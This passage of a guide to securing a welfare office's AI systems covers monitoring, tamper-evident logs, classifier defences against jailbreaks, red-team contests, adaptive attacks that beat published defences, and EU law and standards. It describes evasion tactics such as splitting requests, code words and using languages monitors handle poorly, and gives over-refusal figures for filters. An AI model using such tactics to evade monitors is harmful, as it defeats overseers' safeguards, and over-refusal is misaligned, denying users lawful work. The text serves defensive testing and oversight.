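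*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for more modest access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it carries fewer risks and tests how the system would actually behave. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum does not have to be enough for every purpose. Outside-the-box access may well matter most for the welfare office's model, because the office's most likely failures involve data and settings. For example, an auditor can find an edited threshold in the change record without analyzing the weights.

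The objection from security is that every auditor is another person who could leak something. A developer could lose trade secrets, or the public could be exposed to misuse of a dangerous model. In the welfare office, a leak could expose claimants' medical records or teach fraudsters what the model looks for. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** The auditor sends tests to the operator's computers, which run them on the real model and return the results but never the weights. She can develop the tests on a mock version first. Some results could still let her reconstruct the weights, so the two sides need someone to settle disputes over particular requests.
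- **Physical.** The auditor works in a secure room on the operator's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in this way.
- **Legal.** Contracts and laws impose confidentiality, forbid conflicts of interest and punish violations, as they do for financial auditors.

Casper and colleagues believe these safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that a developer's own employees pose. This is plausible, especially since AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers, but the claim is inferred from other industries rather than measured. They also acknowledge that designing remote access that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

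The security objection justifies controls on how an auditor works, but it is a weak reason to refuse her access. The office already lets engineers and suppliers see sensitive parts of the system under contract. It could give an auditor read-only access to the thresholds, the change record and the decision log, with claimants' names replaced by codes. If she needs original files, the office could provide a room where she can examine them. Because her access would be read-only, an intruder who stole her account could not change anything.

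For the most powerful models, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often if few auditors have the necessary skills and security arrangements.

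Claimants need much less access than auditors, but they do need access to their own cases. Each should be able to obtain her file, the log entries about her, the version of the model that scored her claim and the thresholds that applied that day. The office can keep the fraud model's weights confidential and still publish its fairness threshold, with the date and reason for every change. Knowing that the fairness alert triggers at 0.8 doesn't help anyone cheat on a claim, and a claimant's adviser who saw the threshold drop to 0.6 could question the change.

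## Monitoring the system in use

Access controls don't stop people who misuse the access they are supposed to have, such as the prejudiced investigator. To notice such attacks, the welfare office has to watch what its models receive and produce, and what officials do with the results. It can follow six signals:

| Signal | How the office produces it | What it may reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
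| Inputs unlike the training data | A program measures how far each claim or selfie lies from typical training examples | Evasion, fake faces | A factory closure, a new type of phone |
| Repeated probing | A program groups requests by account and counts near-identical ones | Membership inference, evasion by trial and error | An adviser helping many claimants |
| Harmful requests or outputs | A classifier scores text entering and leaving the language model | Prompt injection, leaked files | A medical letter describing violence |
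| Error and refusal rates by group | Staff check a random sample of decisions, and a program compares the groups | Poisoning, a disabled fairness check | A change in who applies |
| Changed settings | A program compares the hashes of thresholds and instructions in use with the approved ones | An edited threshold | An urgent repair that nobody recorded |
| Overruled decisions | A program counts in the decision log how often officials reject the model's selections | Poisoning, manipulated summaries | New guidance for officials |

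Each signal needs a normal level for comparison. The office could set the limit for unusual claims so that 1% of honest past claims lie beyond it. It receives about 110 claims a day, so it would expect about one honest claim a day to exceed the limit. Ten in one day would be worth investigating, though a factory closure could explain them. An attacker who makes a false claim look typical would escape this check.

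A program can detect probing only if it compares requests over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one will work. The program has to store earlier requests to make this comparison, so this signal intrudes on privacy more than most of the others.

An attack can raise or lower the rate at which officials overrule the model. If poisoning makes the model select a larger number of honest claimants, officials should overrule it more often. If hidden text makes the summariser leave out medical evidence, officials have fewer reasons to disagree, and the rate should fall. The rate will also fall if officials stop reading the files, which is a failure of human review even without an attacker. Managers should not use the rate to judge individual officials, who might then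 agree with the model to protect their own figures.

### Group figures that an average hides

Suppose the attacker who tampered with the fraud model in the earlier example also lowered the fairness threshold, so that no alert arrived. The table adds invented investigation results, assuming that 1,600 of the year's 40,000 claims are fraudulent.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
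| Investigations of foreign-born claimants that find fraud | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 700 (21%) |
| Investigations of native-born claimants that find fraud | 450 of 1,500 (30%) | 430 of 1,300 (33%) |
| All investigations that find fraud | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 580 of 2,000 (29%) |
| Model's accuracy on all 40,000 claims | 94.0% | 93.9% |

Accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, but the office investigates 550 honest foreign-born claimants instead of 350. The attack on the fairness check is visible only in the separate figures for each group.

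In one month the office would investigate about 58 foreign-born claimants, so a fall from 30% to 21% could easily be due to chance. Over three months, chance alone would produce such a fall less than 1% of the time. The office should therefore check quarterly figures as well as monthly ones, and compare them with a fixed earlier period in case an attacker acts gradually.

The figures also depend on investigators recording their findings truthfully. If the prejudiced investigator falsely records fraud by foreign-born claimants, the share of investigations that find fraud may stay at 30%. The office can compare that share with successful appeals and overruled selections for each group, since other people make those decisions.

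### Classifiers for requests and answers

Classifiers can watch a language model for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject, such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a defence that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks:

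1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. The team adds harmless text that contractors collected.
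4. The team trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the model if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

The company tested two versions in different ways. For the prototype, it invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the team's estimate. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real service.

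The team then built a version that needed less computing power and raised fewer false alarms, and tested it automatically. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account with the same title, reports that 86% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Adding the classifiers increased computing power use by 23.7%. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

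In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an AI system whose classifiers blocked questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got the system to answer all eight test questions, and one of the four found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and the company did not update the classifiers during the trial.

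Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the earlier contest's focus on universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert needs reliable answers at nearly every step to carry out a complex scientific process, so a partial jailbreak is much less useful. That argument is fair for chemical weapons, but it doesn't apply to the welfare office, where a single leaked medical letter is enough to cause harm.

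One apparent success in the first contest was due to a programming mistake that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop. An operator therefore has to test the whole system, because an accurate classifier is of little use if the text it flags still reaches the user.

### The 2026 successor and outside tests

Anthropic's researchers later found that attackers could break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in code words. A classifier given only the answer could fail to flag it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained classifiers to assess the answer together with the request.

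The final system has two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to the language model's internal calculations, checks every exchange using almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the combined score is too high.

In the table, a "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

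| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

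The final system saves a great deal of computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it uses about 1% as much as the language model itself.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, which is firmer evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests, and the systems guarded different language models. Expert testers outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and much effort.

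Anthropic also states that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these two figures come from different measurements. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older system refused 0.073% of requests, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused fewer.

All these results come from the company that built the classifiers. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, gives an outside view in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute attributes such progress to added layers of defence and names Anthropic's classifiers as an example, but it does not identify the two systems. It also found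 that protection against other kinds of misuse was much weaker than protection against biological misuse.

The institute and its US counterpart tested several versions of the classifiers before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two bodies found several ways around the classifiers, one of which led the company to redesign the defence. The institute's report cannot be used to confirm the final system's results, because it covers models released up to October 2025 and the trial of that system on real traffic began in December.

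The welfare office could use the same method with its own constitution. Its classifiers would look for instructions hidden in letters and summaries that contain another claimant's details. The published results are weak evidence of how well this would work, because they come from detecting questions about chemical weapons, which is a different task. The office would need its own test letters, including honest ones in which a claimant asks officials to disregard something.

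### The work that false alarms create

A classifier can block requests automatically, but then nobody notices its mistakes. If people check the alarms, the operator needs enough reviewers. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.4% catches nine or ten of the attacks and raises about 4,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is about 0.24%. At three minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 200 hours a day. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful work per shift, the service needs 34 reviewers on duty every day.

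Reviewers would probably not work carefully for long. A reviewer who handles 120 alarms in a shift would see a real attack about once every three and a half shifts, and might well dismiss it out of habit.

An automatic second check can reduce reviewers' workload. If it examines only the flagged requests and confirms 95% of the real attacks and 2% of the false alarms, reviewers receive about 80 false alarms a day instead of 4,000. However, the system then catches 90% of attacks instead of 95%, because an attack has to trigger both checks.

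The operator can recover most of this loss by making the first check more sensitive. In the last row of the table, that check flags 5.5% of requests and catches 99% of attacks. Most of the additional false alarms are easy to recognise, so the second check wrongly confirms only 30 more.

| Design | Requests flagged by first check | Attacks reaching reviewers | False alarms reaching reviewers | Hours of review a day |
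|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One check | 4,010 | 9.5 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Second check added | 4,010 | 9.0 | 80 | 4.5 |
| Second check, more sensitive first check | 55,000 | 9.4 | 110 | 6 |

These invented figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same medical terms as threats, the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less often about which exchanges were suspicious than two separate classifiers did. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

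SHERPA's managed monitoring service makes sense once automatic checks have reduced the alarms to a number that people can examine properly. It would be a poor solution to 4,000 false alarms a day, because outside analysts would have just as much work and the alarms would be no more accurate. But when six hours of alarm checking is spread over day and night, a small organisation might struggle to keep somebody available, while a service could share its night staff among several customers.

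Outsiders who review alarms also need to be able to judge them. An analyst at a security company can recognise a stolen account, but may not know whether a claimant's letter is plausible. Each alarm may also show the analyst a medical file. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers in regulated industries wanted their own staff to do the reviewing, because strict rules govern who may see some of the material. The welfare office could have an outside service watch for probing and changed settings, which does not require access to claimants' text, and have its own officials examine flagged letters.

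### Logs that reveal tampering

All of this monitoring relies on logs, and an intruder has an obvious reason to change them. A tamper-evident log does not prevent changes, but it makes them detectable. Each entry carries a hash of the entry before it:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

H is the program that computes hashes, and h(n) is the hash of entry n combined with the previous hash. Suppose entry 500 records that somebody lowered the fairness threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. If an intruder later changes "0.6" to "0.8", the hash of entry 500 will no longer match the one stored in entry 501. If the intruder deletes entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 will not match the hash of entry 499 either.

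After altering an entry, an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash so that the chain looks intact. The office therefore has to send the latest hash elsewhere, for instance to an outside auditor every hour. When the auditor recalculates the chain from the altered log, the result will not match the hash she already holds. She can then prove that somebody tampered with the log, but she cannot recover the original entries from a hash, so the office also needs a full copy on a computer that its own administrators cannot change.

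An intruder could still alter entries written since the last hourly hash was sent. The auditor should also investigate if a hash fails to arrive, since someone may have switched the log off. Like a signature, the chain does not show that an entry was true when it was written.

Logs can harm the people they protect. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. Deleting personal data is particularly difficult because removing a claimant's details from an entry would break the chain. The office can instead keep her details in a separate file and log only a hash of those details combined with a long random number. If it later deletes the file and the random number, the chain stays intact, and nobody can work out her details by hashing likely guesses.

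### Surveillance and stored text

Monitoring for rare attacks means collecting data about many innocent people. If the service with 1,000,000 requests a day keeps every exchange for 30 days, it holds 30 million exchanges to investigate about 300 attacks. Some of these exchanges will mention illnesses, debts or violence at home. A claimant who knows that a program scans her messages may leave out facts that would support her claim.

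In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, be stored for 30 days, even for business customers with whom it had agreed to store nothing. The company argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests. By default its staff cannot read the stored text, and only a small group of approved reviewers may read it in certain cases, such as after an automatic alarm. Anthropic records each access in what it calls a "tamper-proof log" and deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it longer.

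These limits are sensible, but because flagged text is exempt, a false alarm can keep an innocent person's words in storage longer than everyone else's. The office should set a separate deadline for flagged material and delete it promptly once a reviewer has cleared it.

Many business customers in regulated industries found it hard to use models under this rule, so Anthropic designed a system in which the stored text can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automatic checks look for patterns across sessions and send any alarms to the customer's staff. OpenAI announced a similar approach in August 2026. The company would receive a narrow safety signal without seeing the requests or answers behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

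Both designs are quite new, and the descriptions come from the companies that sell them. They show at least that looking for patterns across requests does not require the supplier to hold the text, although somebody still has to store it. If the welfare office used such a service, the office would keep control of claimants' letters, but the claimants would have no more say than before. Individual subscribers gain less than companies do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers.

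The office can reduce the burden by keeping only the data it needs for each signal. Counting overruled decisions requires no text. A program that detects repeated requests may need the text for only a few days. To compare groups over the long term, the office can keep monthly totals and delete the individual records, except those it needs for appeals. It should combine very small groups or withhold their totals from general reports, because a figure for three people in one village may identify them.

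### Wrongful blocking and uneven errors

A low average refusal rate can still mean many wrongful refusals. At 0.05%, the service with 1,000,000 requests a day refuses 500 of them. With only ten attacks a day, at least 490 of those refusals are wrongful. At the earlier rate of 0.38%, the service would refuse 3,800 requests a day. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, so chemistry students and teachers lose more lawful speech and information than most users.

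In the welfare office, a filter against threats might block a message such as "you'll be the death of me if you stop my money again". The claimant may be angry, but she has a right to complain. The office should let such messages through to an official and block messages automatically only where delay would be dangerous.

Differences in dialect can make the errors more uneven. Suppose 90% of messages are in the majority dialect and the rest are in a minority dialect, and the filter wrongly flags 0.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second. The average is 0.4%, as in the staffing example, but speakers of the minority dialect are more than four times as likely to have a lawful message flagged. There is some reason to expect such gaps, since models tend to do worse on language that was rare in their training data.

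A filter may also miss attacks in a language it handles badly. The AI Security Institute warns that an attacker can talk to a capable model in a language that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. An operator might respond by flagging everything in that language, but this would penalize honest speakers for the filter's weakness. It would be fairer to improve the filter's training data and, until then, send uncertain messages to a reviewer who speaks the language. Translating the training examples, as Anthropic did, should help, but translations of standard English may not capture how people write in a dialect.

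People can challenge a wrongful block only if they know about it. The office should tell the claimant that an automatic filter stopped her message, give the general reason and offer a review by a person. It should not show her the filter's score, because an attacker could use that score to refine an attack. Anthropic reports that government testers did this when they received its classifiers' scores.

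Appeals would take less time to review than one might expect. If one in ten of the 500 people refused each day appealed, and each appeal took three minutes, reviewers would need two and a half hours a day. But counting only successful appeals would miss some mistakes, especially those affecting people who have trouble writing to an official in the majority language. The office should therefore also have reviewers check a random sample of blocked messages in each language, including those nobody has appealed.

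## Testing the protections and showing that legal duties are met

Monitoring tells the welfare office what is happening to its protections in daily use. To find out beforehand whether they would survive an attack, the office has to attack them itself, in a copy of the system where no claimant can lose money. A test has six steps:

1. Fix the threat model: who the attacker is, what that person knows and can reach, and how many attempts the testers may make in that role.
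2. Choose a measure for each rights protection and the worst result the office will accept.
3. Measure the protection with no attack.
4. Attack it with known methods and measure again.
5. Let the testers study the defence, redesign their attacks around it and measure a third time.
6. Repair what failed and repeat the test, then repeat it after every later change to the model, data, settings or tools.

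The office has to set the limits before it sees any results, because a disappointing figure is easy to excuse afterwards. It also needs to test the protections without an attack, because they can fail on their own. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly even without an attacker, for instance when the population changes. The test without an attack should therefore include ordinary difficulties such as old phones and handwritten letters.

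Each test has to measure the protection itself. For the fairness check, that means measuring the difference in errors between groups, and for confidential records, the amount that leaks. For human review, the testers have to count officials' decisions, because testing the summariser alone can't show whether an official would notice a false summary.

All the figures in this table are invented. "Adapted attacks" are those the testers redesigned after studying the defence.

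| Protection | Measure | No attack | Known attacks | Adapted attacks | Limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairness check | Gap between foreign-born and native-born claimants in the share of honest people selected | 0.0 points | 0.3 points | 2.7 points | 1 point |
| Confidential records | Test letters that leak another claimant's details | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 12 of 300 | 0 |
| Explanations | Letters whose stated factors predict the model's decisions on similar cases | 188 of 200 | 186 of 200 | 182 of 200 | At least 180 |
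| Human review | Test files in which the official wrongly stops payment | 6 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 19 of 100 | At most 10 |
| Decision log | Altered or deleted entries that the office detects | Not applicable | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | All |
| For comparison | Fraud model's overall accuracy | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.9% | None set |

All five protections pass against known attacks, but four fail once the testers adapt. The model's accuracy barely changes. The 2.7-point gap comes from the earlier poisoning example, in which the model selects 5.7% of honest foreign-born claimants and 3.0% of honest native-born ones, assuming 4% of claims in each group are fraudulent. The testers knew how the fairness check worked and changed which outcome it counts, so it raised no alert.

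The other failures have specific fixes. All 12 leaks went out through the automatic email that a draft note triggers, which the office's policies did not cover, so the office can close that route. The three undetected changes to the log happened shortly before the hourly hash went to the auditor, so the office can send the hash more often. The testers then need another chance to adapt, because their results apply only to the defences before these repairs.

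The explanations pass only narrowly, with 182 correct letters out of 200. The true rate could plausibly be between about 86% and 94%, so the office can't be confident that the rate is above the 90% minimum. The office could test more letters before deciding.

Testing can itself intrude on privacy if testers work with real medical letters. The office should write fictional files and have claimants' advisers check that they are realistic. It also needs different files in each round, so officials don't recognise a case they have already decided.

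Some changes require only part of the test. A new fairness threshold requires the fairness test, while a new version of the language model requires the tests for leaks and for human review. The office can rerun its stored attacks automatically after each change, and pay testers to adapt their attacks before launch, after major changes and at least once a year. The stored attacks show whether an old fault has returned, but they become weaker evidence of security as the defences are changed to block them.

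### Twelve defences that failed against adapted attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how much the fifth step can change a result. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which ranged from extra instructions in the prompt to retraining the model. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences, whereas the original publications had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

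Two of the defences try to keep a model's attention on the user's request, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the request after the outside text. As few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test succeeded, but more than 95% of adapted attacks succeeded against both defences. The team also held a contest in which over 500 participants found successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none of them.

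Nasr and colleagues blame the way researchers usually test defences. Many reuse a collection of attack texts that worked on earlier models, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. A developer can block every text in such a collection without stopping similar attacks.

The team wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so it allowed its attackers a great deal of computing power and chose the method that looked most promising against each defence. The results therefore don't mean that nine out of ten real attacks would succeed. Someone who posts one letter to the welfare office gets a single attempt and may never learn what happened to it. But if the office buys a defence that anyone can buy, an attacker can practise on another copy for as long as necessary.

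Testers' access to the system should therefore depend on the threat model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the whole model, those who see its scores and those who see only its final answers. In the welfare office, these correspond roughly to an engineer, an investigator and a claimant. A defence that fails only against the engineer may be acceptable if few people have that access and the office watches them closely. If it fails against a claimant who can only write letters, the office should not launch the system.

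### Reading a supplier's claim

Suppose a supplier advertises a filter that "blocks 99% of prompt injections". The percentage describes the attacks in the supplier's test as much as it describes the filter. Before relying on it, the office should ask:

- Who designed the attacks, and did they know how the filter works?
- Could they try again after a failure, and how often?
- What counted as a success, and would it have harmed a claimant?
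- How many honest letters did the filter block in the same test, and in which languages?
- Which version did the supplier test, and has it changed since?

Even when a reported 99% block rate is accurate, a persistent attacker can still get through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Limiting repeated attempts may therefore protect the office more than a slightly better filter would.

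A supplier may refuse to publish its attack texts because they would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the texts, but not the number of attempts, what the testers knew or the results. The supplier can also let the office's own testers attack the product under a confidentiality agreement.

### What zero failures proves

In the welfare office's first two rounds, none of the 300 test letters caused a leak. This result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that it is zero.

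Let p be the chance that a letter causes a leak. If the trials are independent, the chance of no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper limit | Estimate from 3/n |
|---:|---:|---:|
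| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

So 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%. If the office received 500 such letters a year, about five could still cause a leak. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule applies separately to each group the office wants to protect. If only 15 of the 300 letters were in a minority language and none of those 15 failed, the failure rate for that language could still be as high as 18%, far above the overall limit of 1%.

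Independent tests are harder to create than they seem. Testers might write ten attacks and have a program reword each one 30 times to produce 300 letters. If all the rewordings of each attack fail for the same reason, the office has learned about only ten attacks, and the upper limit could be as high as 26%. Repeating one change to the decision log 300 times would be even less informative, because the same check would catch it each time.

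The limit also holds only for attacks like those in the test. The 3/n rule treats the trials as a random sample of everything the office may face, but an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the sample left out. In the invented test, one round of 300 letters produced no leaks and the next 300 produced 12, a rate of 4%. The calculation for the earlier round was correct, but the attacks had changed. An office that reports "no failures in 300 trials" should also state who designed the attacks and what those designers knew.

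### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and whether to reduce or withdraw them. The fraud model probably belongs in this group, since its selections can stop a claimant's payments.

The Act distinguishes a provider, who develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, from a deployer, who uses one. The welfare office is both for its fraud model. Five of the Act's articles correspond closely to its protections and tests:

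| Article | Duty | Timing | What the office's test can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider identifies and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and tests against measures and thresholds defined in advance | Before and during use | Threat model, limits, all three sets of results |
| 12, records | The provider builds the system to log events automatically | During use | Share of altered entries detected |
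| 14, human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can understand, disregard, override and stop it, and know the danger of trusting it too much | Design before use, oversight during it | Officials' wrong decisions under attack |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The provider achieves an appropriate level of all three | Before and during use | Error gaps, leaks |
| 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and certain other deployers describe the use, the people affected, the likely harms, the oversight and the complaints procedure | Before first use, with updates | Who would suffer from each failure |

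The deployer must also monitor the system and retain the logs it controls, normally for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents, a duty that becomes relevant after a successful attack.

In the text that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes online, Article 15 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't on the list, although it could count as an input designed to make a model err. Providers also have to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

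The article's cybersecurity duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it leaves out some of the welfare office's most likely attackers. The prejudiced investigator is authorised to record outcomes, and a manager who lowers the fairness threshold to keep a discriminatory model running is also an insider. Article 9 fills part of the gap because it covers foreseeable risks to fundamental rights regardless of who causes them. The office should therefore test its protections against insider attacks as part of its risk management, even if its cybersecurity documents are complete without these tests.

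The face matcher could fall outside these duties, because the Act's high-risk category for remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The office should still test it to the same standard, because it is a login check, like the one attacked in Brazil, and controls access to claimants' money.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the regulation postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The fraud model would come under this date. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Before the change was adopted,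 the compliance website Agent Liability EU expected the Article 27 assessment to move to December 2027 as well, which is consistent with its being one of the high-risk duties.

National law can add penalties. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that Italy introduced criminal penalties, in force since 30 September 2026, for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI.

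The welfare office has good reason to start measuring now rather than wait until December 2027. Claimants can lose their payments before then, and starting now will give the office a year of earlier results to compare with.

### The Council of Europe's convention and HUDERIA

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It places duties on states, which must pass them on through their own laws or other measures. Article 16 requires states to ensure that risks to human rights are identified, assessed and reduced throughout a system's life, taking account of the views of people whose rights are at stake. Where appropriate, states must also require testing before first use and after significant changes.

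The convention had not entered into force by late June 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and then a three-month waiting period. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but isn't a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. In June the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU's ratification without a date of entry into force.

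HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for carrying out such assessments. Its committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as guidance, so states may use another method. HUDERIA grew out of the earlier proposal by Leslie and colleagues. It has four parts:

1. Analyse the context and decide whether the system needs a fuller assessment.
2. Involve the people it may affect.
3. Assess the likely effects on rights by their scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
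4. Plan how to prevent or reduce the harm and give people a remedy.

The assessors return to these steps when the system or its surroundings change.

HUDERIA would lead the welfare office to consider the claimant without rent money more reliably than a cybersecurity checklist would. However, it doesn't specify attacks or provide a way to measure a protection during an attack. The office can use the two together, with claimants and their advisers helping to decide which harms are unacceptable and testers finding out whether an attacker can cause them.

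### What the technical standards require

A technical standard turns a general duty into requirements that an engineer can carry out and an auditor can check. The European standards organisation ETSI sets out 13 principles, from design to disposal, in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, wrote the draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to support the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

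The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant documents for voluntary use. One classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and discusses the limits of known defences. The other, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), covers risks more broadly.

| | ETSI EN 304 223 | Draft prEN 18282 | NIST guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
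| Testing | Security tests before release and deployment | Tests for poisoning, manipulated inputs, confidentiality and combined attacks | Evaluate and document security and resilience |
| Attacker's knowledge | No specific provision | A separate clause | Classifies attacks by it |
| Testing after changes | Recommended after major updates | A separate clause on when to test | Evaluate regularly during use |
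| Independent testers | Recommended | A clause on red-team testing (simulated attacks by a test team) | Recommends assessors who did not build the system |
| Effects on rights | No test | Leaves them to other requirements | Separate evaluations of fairness, privacy and explanations |

The ETSI standard requires ("shall") developers to test what they release and operators to test before deployment. It only recommends ("should") that they check whether outputs reveal training data, repeat the security tests after a major update, and use independent testers, so an organisation could comply without ever letting an outsider test its system.

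ETSI's standard barely covers the claimant. Its end-users are employees and consumers who use a system, and a claimant doesn't use the fraud model. It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions, which, taken literally, excludes her. This may be a drafting error, since the standard elsewhere recommends supporting affected entities after an incident. The standard also allows operators to weigh their controls against cost and their own tolerance for risk, but it has no matching provision on how much risk a claimant should bear.

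The European draft comes closer to the procedure described above, with separate clauses on attacker knowledge, when to test and acceptance criteria. Its introduction states that attacks can harm fundamental rights, but a note in its definitions describes cybersecurity risk in terms of harm to an organisation. The draft does not replace requirements on human oversight or fundamental rights. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment at the same time.

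NIST's framework covers the effects on people most broadly, because it has separate evaluations for fairness, privacy and explanations as well as security. An organisation could complete all of these evaluations and still not know how fair its model is during an attack. None of the three bodies specifically requires testers to attack the system and then measure the rights protection again, as in the welfare office's table.

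### How a standard comes to count in law

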